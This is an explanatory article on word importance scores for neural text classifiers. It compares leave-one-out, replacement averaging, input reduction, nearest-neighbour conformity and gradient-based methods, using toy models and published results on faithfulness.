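# Word importance scores for text classifiers and how to test them

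## What a word importance score claims

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text a label from a fixed list. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, flag hate speech, or predict from the facts of a court case which articles of a human rights convention are at stake. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks with millions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given review was labeled positive. Word importance scores are an attempt to explain such results by giving each word in a text a number that should reflect how much it mattered to the classifier's output on that text. Research papers also call these scores feature attributions, saliency scores or highlight explanations.

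### From text to prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model takes as input. A token is a whole word or a piece of one, so a rare word may become three or four tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents it in the model. The embeddings pass through a series of hidden layers. Each layer turns the lists it receives into new lists, and in most current designs it also mixes information between positions, so the numbers at the position of "bad" can depend on a "not" before it.

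The last layer produces one number per label, called the class score or logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(c) is the logit of label c and K is the number of labels. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence.

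Anyone who computes a word importance score has to choose which of these outputs to explain, and the choice can change how important a word appears. Suppose a classifier has two labels and the losing label's logit stays at 0. If removing a word lowers the winning logit from 4 to 2, confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.88, but if it lowers the logit from 8 to 6, confidence falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for scoring words, uses logits by default for a related reason. Softmax makes each label's confidence depend on every label's logit, so a word can raise the confidence in "joy" merely by lowering the logit of "sadness". The library also reports scores for whole words unless the user asks for tokens, because word pieces are hard for people to interpret.

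### What a highlighted sentence looks like

Software usually displays the scores as colours laid over the text, with one colour for words that push towards the predicted label, another for words that push against it, and a stronger shade for a larger number. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, an earlier library of the same kind, give a good example. They fed the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" to a sentiment classifier, which returned "Positive" with a confidence of 0.922. (Their text describes the sentence as misclassified as "Negative", but the output they print contradicts this.) One scoring method, SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of present and absent words, gave these numbers for the "Positive" label:

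| Great | movie | for | a | great | nap | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A human reader sees at once that "nap" makes the sentence an insult. According to these scores, the classifier got nothing from "nap", while the two occurrences of "great" account for 0.70 of the total of 0.98. That would be useful to know if it is true, but other methods gave quite different scores for the same prediction.

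People most often want such a picture for debugging. They hope the highlighted words will reveal why a classifier makes mistakes, but sometimes the words don't. Poché and colleagues sketch a case in which a practitioner inspects an emotion classifier and finds that the highlighted words look sensible, although several predictions are wrong. The cause turns out to be that two sources of data numbered the labels differently, which no highlighting of the input words would have shown.

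Scores have a better record at exposing shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but would not do so elsewhere. The standard example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the scoring method LIME. The paper's classifier separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. The highlighted words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were labeled "Atheism", so the 94% accuracy was very weak evidence that the classifier could tell the two subjects apart.

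People also use scores to justify a decision to those it affects, and wrong scores do the most harm in this use. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) studied a classifier that predicts alleged violations from the facts of cases before the European Court of Human Rights. They warn that an explanation that misrepresents the model can make biased reasoning look principled. They added a training penalty meant to weaken social stereotypes in the model. The gap in outcomes between demographic groups did not shrink, but the SHAP explanations changed. In all five training runs, the top-scored words alone reproduced the prediction less well than before. An auditor who inferred from the changed explanations that the model's fairness had also changed would have been wrong.

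### Four questions behind one number

All of these uses treat "how much the word mattered" as one quantity. In practice people ask at least four different things of it:

- How strongly does the output react to a small change in the word?
- How much did the word contribute, compared with its absence?
- Would the word alone suffice for this output?
- What has the model learned in general about this word, or about words like it?

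Because a word like "superb" can't be changed slightly, a gradient instead measures the rate at which the output changes as the word's embedding moves. This rate can be very different from the word's contribution. Suppose the logit for "positive" is 8 when "superb" is present and 0 when it is absent, and the logit for "negative" stays at 0. Removing the word then lowers confidence from 0.9997 to 0.5. But confidence as a function of the logit is almost flat at 8, with a slope of about 0.0003, so a small change to the embedding will usually have almost no effect. Both results are correct because they measure the effects of different changes.

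Measuring a word's contribution against its absence sounds more natural, but it requires a definition of absence. One can delete the word and close the gap, replace its embedding with zeros, put a neutral mask token in its place, or substitute other words that would fit. These choices often give different scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such scores, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method makes assumptions of this kind, and that a score has meaning only relative to them. A report that "great" scored 0.35 is therefore incomplete unless it also states those assumptions.

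A word can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give the example "I hate women". A good hate speech detector should need the word "women" to flag this sentence, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But the word should be far from enough, because merely mentioning women is not hate speech either. A single importance score combines necessity and sufficiency into one number. Balkır and colleagues estimate them separately. For necessity, they replace the word and count how often the prediction changes. For sufficiency, they keep the word, replace other parts of the sentence and count how often the prediction stays the same. The two estimates can reveal different faults. If a group's name is enough by itself, the detector will tend to flag harmless sentences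 such as "I live with two women". If the name is hardly needed, the detector will tend to flag abuse of things that are not people, such as cauliflower.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows that these problems arise even in a four-line model, far simpler than a neural network. Its sentiment rule returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. On "The movie was good, it was actually nice" it returns 0.7. One can argue that only "nice" matters, since the rule returns its answer before checking for "good". One can also argue that "good" matters somewhat, since without "nice" it would have kept the output at 0.6 instead of 0. An averaging method of the SHAP kind takes the second view, giving 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good". Camburu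 and colleagues regard both answers as correct explanations of the same prediction, and it is hard to disagree when the whole model is visible.

### Why one text does not settle what the model has learned

People usually want to know what a classifier relies on in general, such as message headers or gender, and they look at a highlighted sentence to find out. But a score applies only to a word in a particular text. Because the model mixes information between positions, the same word can strongly favor a label in one sentence and have no effect, or favor the opposite label, in another.

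Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, measured how poorly conclusions drawn from word scores in one text can generalize to other texts. In one review, a sentiment classifier's SHAP scores were 0.48 for "memorable" and −0.02 for "for". They used the rest of the data to test two rules based on these scores, one that strongly positive words get high scores and one that filler words get scores near zero. Words more positive than "memorable" scored at least 0.48 only 3.1% of the time. To make the first rule hold about 90% of the time, they had to lower the minimum score to −0.01, which reduces the rule to little more than the claim that positive words rarely score below zero. Filler words scored between −0.05 and 0.05 64% of the time. In the sentence "They felt like the same movie to me", the bland word "same" scored −0.82.

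Attanasio and colleagues conclude from the nap example that "great" pushes the classifier towards "Positive" regardless of context. They may well be right, but their evidence is seven numbers from one sentence, and establishing the claim would take many sentences with "great" in many contexts. The newsgroup case is stronger because Ribeiro and colleagues looked beyond one message. The score raised a suspicion about "Posting", and a count over the whole training set supported it.

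Researchers can often show that a model's hidden layers contain some piece of information, such as the tense of a verb, but this does not show that the model used it on the text at hand. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than a hundred explanation methods, points out that models learn such information even when it has no bearing on the label.

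### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

A word importance score can be wrong and still look convincing, whatever it is meant to measure. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that research papers often conflate: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, will mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

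Lyu and colleagues illustrate the gap between faithfulness and plausibility with two extremes. A printout of every number inside the model would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody, while a list of the words that human readers say they would use themselves would be perfectly plausible but contain no information about the model. An odd-looking score is therefore ambiguous. If "the" and "a" are highlighted, the scoring method may have failed, or the classifier may really rely on those words because of some quirk in its training data. People looking for shortcuts hope to catch the second case, and they would miss it if they threw out scores that look strange.

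The scores normally can't be compared with right answers, because a trained network has none. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that people who understood the model well enough to mark an explanation right or wrong would not need the explanation. Asking annotators to underline the important words doesn't help, because they underline what ought to matter, and that measures plausibility. The full record of the computation doesn't provide right answers either. Every multiplication can be inspected, but none is labelled with the word it belongs to, and the four questions would each divide up the credit differently. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any usable explanation will be strictly faithful, since it has to leave things out, and they would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of texts.

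In practice, researchers test scores indirectly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most work still defines faithfulness informally or through particular tests, and proposes two conditions instead. The scores should predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input, and the alterations should be of a kind that appeared in training. The second condition is needed because many scoring methods, as well as the tests that delete top-ranked words, use out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. The model still returns an output for such an input, but that output may be a poor guide to how the model behaves on ordinary text. For example, if three words are deleted from a review, the remaining text may be gibberish, and a drop in confidence could come from the gibberish rather than from the loss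 of those three words.

### Two toy classifiers

These difficulties don't arise when the classifier is small enough to write down in full. Each of the two classifiers below uses two words and has four possible inputs, each with a defined output, so no input is out-of-distribution. A variable is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent.

The either-word rule looks for "gripping" (g) and "moving" (m) in a film review and returns g + m − gm:

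| "gripping" | "moving" | Output |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 |
| present | absent | 1 |
| absent | present | 1 |
| present | present | 1 |

The negation rule looks for "not" (n) and "bad" (b) and returns −b + 2nb, where a negative output stands for a negative review:

| "not" | "bad" | Output |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 |
| absent | present | −1 |
| present | absent | 0 |
| present | present | +1 |

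When a review contains both "gripping" and "moving", the output is 1. We know exactly how the rule produced that output, but we still have to decide whether to credit one word, give each word half the credit, or give each word all of it. The phrase "not bad" raises a similar problem. Its output is +1, although "not" alone has no effect and "bad" alone lowers the output to −1. "Bad" could be scored as a positive word in this text, as a negative word, or only together with "not" as a single phrase.

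## Removing one word and measuring confidence or nearest neighbours

The most direct way to find out how much a word mattered is to remove it and run the classifier again. If confidence in the original prediction falls sharply, the word gets a high score. This method is called leave-one-out. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko described a version of it in 2008, and Li, Monroe and Jurafsky applied it to neural text models in 2016. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models that companies offer online without revealing the weights.

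### The procedure, and two words that score zero

Let x be the text, y the label that the classifier predicts for it, and f(y|x) its confidence. For each word w, remove w, run the classifier on the rest, and note the new probability of y, even if a different label now has a higher one. The score is

g(w) = f(y|x) − f(y|x without w)

A positive score means that confidence fell when the word was removed, so the word supported the prediction. A negative score means that confidence rose. Scoring a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, which is 21 for a typical film review sentence and thousands for a court judgment. When that is too many runs, people often use gradient × input, which approximates the effect of every removal at once.

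Here is what leave-one-out gives for the two toy classifiers when both words are present:

| Rule and words | Full output | Without the first word | Without the second word | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-word rule: "gripping", "moving" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Negation rule: "not", "bad" | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 and 1 |

Under the either-word rule, both words score zero, although nothing else in the review could have produced the output. Each zero correctly shows that the output doesn't need that word while the other is present. The two words still matter together, since removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Removing words in groups can catch such cases, but the number of groups grows quickly. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

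The negation rule has the opposite problem. The two scores add up to 3, but the output with both words is only 1 higher than the output with neither. Removing either word removes the term 2nb, so both scores include it. Leave-one-out scores are therefore not shares of the output. "Bad" also gets a positive score, because "not" has no effect without it. That is right for this phrase, but it would surprise anyone who expected the score to reflect the usual meaning of "bad".

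### Choosing how to remove a word

For a neural network, the formula doesn't specify how to remove a word. One can delete it, replace it with a placeholder such as a mask token, set its embedding to zero, or substitute other words that would fit. The last option involves trying several words and averaging the outputs, and is meant to address a problem with the other three. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." A sentiment classifier rated this positive with a confidence of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, which stands for zero, confidence fell to 0.890. The comma therefore scores 0.089, although it is unlikely to carry any sentiment. They attribute the drop to the out-of-distribution problem, since networks tend to be less confident on unusual inputs.

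They instead estimate the output without the word by averaging over replacements:

f(y|x without w) ≈ Σ p(v | rest of x) · f(y|x with v in place of w)

The sum runs over candidate tokens v, and the weights p(v | rest of x) come from BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. Replacing the comma with "a" gives a confidence of 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of 0.002, so that word lowers the average by about 0.001. Kim and colleagues then take the difference in log-odds, log₂[p/(1−p)], rather than in probability, which keeps differences visible when confidence is close to 1. Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced the word.

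Trying many replacements for a word takes much more computation than deleting it. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and even after Kim and colleagues dropped candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001, an average of 791 remained for each position. At that rate, a 20-word sentence would need almost 16,000 runs of the classifier. Raising the cutoff to 0.001 leaves 33 candidates per position, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the full vocabulary.

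Harbecke and Alt (2020) proposed nearly the same method in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. They argued for it with a thought experiment in which a classifier treats every ungrammatical sentence as negative. The classifier correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting almost any word would make the sentence ungrammatical and flip the label. Many words would therefore look important in a positive review and hardly any in a negative one, whatever the words mean.

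They also compared the scores from likely replacements with the scores from deletion. The average correlation was 0.52 on sentiment classification but only 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Two people who both report using leave-one-out could therefore publish quite different highlights for the same classifier. We can't determine from these correlations which highlights would be right.

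Averaging over replacements also changes what the score measures, because it compares a word with others that might have stood in its place instead of with no word at all. The classifier correctly labeled "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative, and deleting "forced" made little difference because "condescending" was still there. But BERT's suggested replacements for "forced" included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and with any of these the probability of the negative label fell below 0.001. Averaging over replacements therefore gave "forced" a high score.

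The comparison goes wrong when the context makes a word predictable. The original word is itself one of the candidates, so in plain probabilities the score equals

(1 − p(w)) × [f(y|x) − average output over the other candidates]

where p(w) is the likelihood of the original word. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979, so its score can't exceed about 0.02 even if the whole prediction depends on it. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that the scores of such words stayed near zero even after they had replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers. This affects a lot of words. In film reviews, BERT's first guess for a missing word was correct about 49% of the time.

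Across three tasks, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that averaging over BERT's replacements for a single word scores its importance better than simply deleting it. Kim and colleagues had reported an advantage for averaging, but their test also used BERT to replace words. When Pham and colleagues deleted words in the test instead, averaging came last of four methods on both datasets they tried.

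They also doubt that deleting one word does much damage. It lowered the accuracy of their BERT classifiers by only 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26. This is reassuring, but leave-one-out scores could still be distorted, because they measure changes in confidence that are often too small to flip a label. The comma in "great fun", for example, would not have affected accuracy. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, find that placeholders still skew predictions systematically, in tests that include a newer language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

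Plain deletion seems a sensible default for single words, since it takes little compute and nobody has clearly shown that the more compute-intensive alternative is better. It is worth repeating the calculation with at least one other kind of removal and trusting only the words that score high each time.

### Input reduction

All of these variants still assume that a classifier loses confidence when it loses evidence. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this assumption by removing the words that seemed to matter least. Their procedure, input reduction, works as follows:

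1. Score every word in the text.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. If the prediction stays the same, score the remaining words again and remove another.
4. Stop when any further removal would change the prediction.

One would expect the most important words to be left at the end. To find the shortest possible remnants, Feng and colleagues also tried several removal orders for each text. Their tasks included reading comprehension, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). They shortened only the question or the hypothesis.

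In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the single word "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "dancing" and kept its label, "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.71. On average, 2.3 words of a question and 1.5 words of a hypothesis remained. People's score on the reading comprehension questions fell from 81 to 32 when they saw only the remaining words. When Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between these words and an equally short random selection from the same text, people were almost evenly split.

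The scores also changed sharply as words were removed. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of a single word rated unimportant. A model that added up separate contributions from each word, as a highlighted sentence suggests, would not behave this way.

Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to overconfidence. Networks are trained to be confident on ordinary text but not to be unsure about fragments. If so, a drop in confidence is a poor measure of lost evidence, which is a problem for leave-one-out scores because they are based on that drop. To support this explanation, they trained the models further to be uncertain about the remnants. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, and the question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?".

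But the words that remain may contain more evidence than people can see. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found that image classifiers stayed confident with 95% of an image masked. In one large image collection, border pixels alone were enough to train and test a classifier, so fragments that mean nothing to a person can carry real information about the label. Something similar could be true of text. When Feng and colleagues gave their shortened hypotheses to a second model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the first 81% of the time. The two models could share a quirk because they were trained on the same data, but they could also have learned the same real pattern, such as a tendency for hypotheses with "dancing" to be contradictions. And a model that answers correctly when the question is cut to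 "did" still has the whole paragraph, which may make one answer likely whatever the question is.

If the model's confidence is unfounded, scores derived from it are unreliable. But if the model has learned a real but shallow pattern, a score that highlights "dancing" is faithful and the model is at fault. Feng and colleagues accept this for one of their own examples, in which a model was asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" about a paragraph that covers two teams, and barely needed the word "Broncos". They say that a low score for the word would expose the model's failure rather than a mistake in the scoring method.

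### Counting neighbours instead of reading confidence

Three members of the same group then looked for a better measure of evidence than confidence. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, keep the idea of removing one word, but they measure how much support the prediction has among the training examples. They took the underlying technique, deep k-nearest neighbours, from work by Papernot and McDaniel, who had applied it to images. It leaves the trained network as it is and changes only how the final decision is made:

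1. Run every training example through the network and store its representation at each layer, meaning the list of numbers that the layer produces for the whole text. Label each stored example with the network's own prediction for it.
2. Run the new text through the network and find the 75 stored examples closest to it at each layer.
3. Predict a label from the labels of these neighbours, in place of the softmax output.
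4. Compute conformity, the share of the neighbours that have the predicted label.

One of their networks had five such layers, so each prediction rested on 375 neighbours. With k neighbours at each of L layers, conformity is

c(y|x) = (number of neighbours labeled y, over all layers) / (k × L)

and the score of a word is the drop in conformity when the word is removed:

g(w) = c(y|x) − c(y|x without w)

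Here is an invented example with two layers and five neighbours at each. The classifier labels the text "truly gripping film" as positive.

| Text | Confidence | Positive neighbours, layer 1 | Positive neighbours, layer 2 | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly gripping film | 0.98 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.9 |
| gripping film | 0.93 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.9 |
| truly film | 0.90 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.3 |
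| truly gripping | 0.97 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.9 |

When measured by confidence, "truly" scores 0.05, "gripping" 0.08 and "film" 0.01. When measured by conformity, "gripping" scores 0.6 and the other two words score zero. Without "gripping", the classifier's confidence in its answer is still fairly high, but most of the text's nearest neighbours are now training examples that the classifier labels as negative.

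Conformity is meant to fall where confidence stays high for no good reason. A text gets high conformity only if its neighbours' labels agree at every layer, and a meaningless fragment is less likely to meet that condition than to get a high softmax output. However, the calculation always returns 75 neighbours, no matter how far away they are. If a fragment is unlike anything in the training data, its nearest examples could still all have the same label, which would give it a conformity of 1. Repeating input reduction with conformity in place of confidence would test this, but Wallace and colleagues do not report doing so.

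### What the neighbour scores achieved

Wallace and colleagues first checked whether the nearest-neighbour rule was as accurate as softmax. They tested LSTMs, which process a text word by word, and convolutional networks, which process short runs of words. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film review sentences, the LSTM classified 86.7% correctly with softmax and 86.6% with neighbours. On four other single-sentence tasks, the two rules differed by at most 0.4 points for either network. On SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, the LSTM scored 81.2% with softmax and 81.0% with neighbours.

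The two rules can have equal accuracy and still label many reviews differently. If one is wrong on 13.3% of the reviews and the other on 13.4%, they could disagree on as many as 26.7%. A better comparison is the share of reviews to which they give the same label. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) uses this measure, called "label agreement", to compare networks with their nearest neighbours on images, but Wallace and colleagues report only accuracy. Even perfect label agreement would not show that both rules depend on the same words. Conformity scores explain the neighbour rule, so someone who deploys that rule can use them as they stand. If the deployed model is the ordinary softmax classifier, the scores explain a related model instead.

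Conformity, the neighbour score, highlighted fewer words than confidence or the gradient method. Wallace and colleagues divided each word's score by the total for its sentence and counted the word as highlighted if the result passed 0.05. In the SST test sentences, which average 20.2 words, conformity highlighted an average of 3.65 words, confidence 5.79 and the gradient method 5.32. In "an intelligent fiction about learning through cultural clash", confidence and the gradient method highlighted almost half of the words, including "fiction" and "clash".

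Fewer highlights are easier to read, but they are more faithful only if the words left unhighlighted had no effect. Dividing the scores by their total also hides how large they were. In the invented example, it turns the confidence scores of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.01 into 0.36, 0.57 and 0.07, so all three words count as highlighted, although removing any one of them changes the output by less than 0.1.

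Wallace and colleagues ran a more specific test on the word "terribly". In "talented and terribly charismatic" it strengthens the praise, but both older methods scored it as negative. To see whether this was a pattern, they took positive reviews that contained "great", replaced "great" with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front, which gave them 66 sentences. They ranked the words in each sentence from most negative (1) to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 7.9 with conformity, 1.68 with confidence and 1.1 with the gradient method.

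They conclude that conformity accounts for context, while the older methods rely on a word's usual sentiment. But the test is valid only if the LSTM itself treated "terribly" as praise. If its confidence rises when "terribly" is removed, the word was lowering the softmax output, and a negative score is correct. LSTMs trained on film reviews may well have treated "terribly" as a bad sign wherever it appeared. The ranks show that conformity agrees better with human readers, which is evidence of plausibility. Whether it is also more faithful depends on what the model did with the word, which nobody checked.

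### Ranking the giveaway words in SNLI

The paper's closest thing to a test of faithfulness uses known flaws in SNLI. Crowd workers wrote the dataset's hypotheses, and their habits left words that give away the label, called artifacts. For contradictions, they often wrote that somebody was sleeping or that nobody was there. For entailments, they often replaced a detail with something general, such as "outside" for "playing in a park". A model that sees only the hypothesis can therefore do considerably better than one that always picks the most common label.

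Gururangan and colleagues had listed the words most strongly tied to each label in 2018. Wallace and colleagues took the top five for each and looked at where they ranked among the words of the hypothesis, with 1 as the most important. These are some of the averages:

| Label | Word | Conformity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outside | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| Entailment | animal | 2.00 | 4.73 |
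| Neutral | tall | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| Neutral | competition | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| Contradiction | nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| Contradiction | no | 2.53 | 5.74 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than confidence did, and the two tied on "nobody". Wallace and colleagues suggest that conformity could therefore help find biases a model has learned.

This is better evidence than the highlight counts, since a human reader would not think of "tall" as a sign of neutrality. But the list comes from word counts in the dataset, so it shows which words a model could exploit, not which ones this model did. If the LSTM made little use of "competition", the rank of 5.56 that confidence gave it would be more faithful. Conformity may also have a built-in advantage in this test. It measures how the training examples near a text are labeled, so a word that consistently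 appears with one label in the training data could easily affect it, even where the softmax layer gives the word little weight.

### Why rescaling confidence does not help

Wallace and colleagues tried to correct the model's overconfidence with temperature scaling, the standard correction, while keeping the rest of the method. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T before softmax, with T chosen on held-out data so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They found that the highlights looked much the same, although they give no numbers. They attribute this to the correction lowering confidence on both the full text and the shortened texts.

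With two labels, temperature scaling never changes the order of the words' importance scores. Confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits and rises with it, and dividing every gap by the same T preserves their order. Scaling can, however, change the relative size of the scores. Suppose the gap is 8 for the full text, 6 without one word and 2 without another. Removing these words lowers confidence by 0.002 and 0.119, so the weaker word has about 2% of the total. With T = 4 the scores become 0.063 and 0.258, and the weaker word's share rises to 20%, which is worse for someone who wants fewer highlighted words.

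Conformity doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either. Wallace and colleagues describe a review that expresses its praise in four different ways. As with the either-word rule, removing one of them hardly changes the neighbours because the other three remain, and sometimes no word gets a significant score. They think confidence does somewhat better here because it responds to every small change in the output. When conformity leave-one-out finds no important words, this can therefore mean either that the evidence is weak or that there is plenty of it, and the conformity of the full text only partly helps to distinguish the two.

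### Nearest neighbours in transformer classifiers

Transformers, the design behind BERT and almost all current language models, have since replaced LSTMs and convolutional networks. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) applied nearest neighbours to BERT and its variant RoBERTa. They used only the last layer, which worked best for them, and gave closer neighbours more weight. They examined the neighbours to learn which training examples a prediction resembled, not to score words.

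Rajani and colleagues found readable patterns in the neighbours of SNLI texts, whereas Wallace and colleagues had found that the neighbours of SST and SNLI texts made no sense to people. In one case, Rajani and colleagues had enlarged BERT's training set with examples that crowd workers had edited to change the label. The model then labeled a neutral pair of sentences as a contradiction. Many of the pair's nearest neighbours were contradictions containing "not", and LIME gave "not" the highest score in the pair. Rajani and colleagues then looked beyond this one pair, much as Ribeiro and colleagues did with "Posting". They found "not" in about 37% of the original training examples and 60% of the enlarged set, and BERT's accuracy on entailments with a negation was 10% lower after training on the enlarged set.

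They also tested whether the model depends on these neighbours. They removed the 10% of the 1,666 training examples that appeared most often as neighbours, then retrained BERT. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. The neighbours are therefore not arbitrary, but the test did not examine individual words, so it doesn't show whether a drop in conformity is a better word score than a drop in confidence.

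Later work has mostly gone in other directions. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 review by Sun, Yang and colleagues, lists only two representative papers on interpretation through nearest neighbours, one by Wallace and colleagues and one by Rajani and colleagues. More recent papers try to explain classifiers that are themselves based on distance. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) looks for small parts of an input that are enough to justify the classifier's output. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a classifier can be rewritten as a neural network, so its output can be traced back to the input layer by layer. Methods like these might one day score words for the neighbour rule without removing any. They do not retest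 conformity leave-one-out on transformers, and the evidence for it still comes from the LSTMs and convolutional networks tested in 2018.

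## Gradient scores and integrated gradients

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the classifier for every word. Gradient scores replace those runs with an estimate from calculus. After one ordinary run, a single backward pass through the network (the operation that training also uses) gives the gradient of the output with respect to every embedding in the text, however many words it has. Unlike leave-one-out, the calculation needs the model's weights.

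### Gradient × input as an estimate of removal

Take one word, multiply its embedding e by a factor t, and leave the other words alone. At t = 1 the text is intact. At t = 0 the embedding is all zeros, which is one way to remove the word. If f(t) is the classifier's output, leave-one-out with zeros computes f(1) − f(0). If f were a straight line, this difference would equal its slope, so the slope at t = 1 can serve as an estimate. By the chain rule, that slope is

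f′(1) = e₁ × ∂f/∂e₁ + … + e_d × ∂f/∂e_d = e · ∇f

where d is the length of the embedding and ∇f is the gradient with respect to it. This dot product is the gradient × input score, and it is the gradient method that Wallace and colleagues compared with conformity.

The estimate is exact for the two toy classifiers because their outputs follow a straight line when only one word varies. In "not bad", the slope of −b + 2nb is 2b = 2 for "not" and −1 + 2n = 1 for "bad", the same as the leave-one-out scores. For "gripping" and "moving", the slopes are 1 − m and 1 − g, which are 0 when both words are present, so gradient × input also gives redundant words a score of zero. In a neural network, the output usually curves between t = 1 and t = 0, so the estimate can be far off even for a single word.

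### Signed scores, unsigned scores and word pieces

Some software reports the norm, or length, of the gradient instead of its dot product with the embedding. Suppose a word has the embedding (4, 3) and the gradient (3, −4). The norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, but the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0. Some small changes to this embedding would affect the output, but shrinking it slightly towards zero would not. The norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's embedding, while the dot product estimates what the word contributed compared with its absence. Because a norm is never negative, it can't separate words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. The label "gradient-based" doesn't specify which of these two quantities a score is.

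The choice between dot products and norms also affects how to combine the scores of a word's pieces. It makes sense to add dot products, because their sum is, to first order, the change in the output when all the pieces are removed. Adding norms doesn't estimate that change, and it favours words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. Averaging norms can hide one important piece among several unimportant ones.

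Leaving a word's pieces separate can make methods disagree in ways that mean little. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) shows the sentence "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest" with highlights from two methods. One has "gr" among its top-scored tokens and the other has "ea", but both are pieces of "greasiest".

### Saturation

Gradients also make the choice between logits and probabilities more important. Suppose a classifier has two labels. The losing label's logit stays at 0, and one word raises the winning label's logit from 0 to 6, in proportion to t. Confidence is then 0.5 without the word and 0.9975 with it.

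| How the word is scored | Score |
|---|---|
| Removal, measured in confidence | 0.498 |
| Gradient × input on confidence | 0.015 |
| Gradient × input on the logit | 6 |

The slope of confidence with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), where p is the confidence. At p = 0.9975, the slope is about 0.0025. Multiplying it by 6 gives 0.015, which understates the effect of removal by a factor of more than 30. The slope is this small because of saturation, the same flattening that gave "superb" a tiny gradient in the earlier example.

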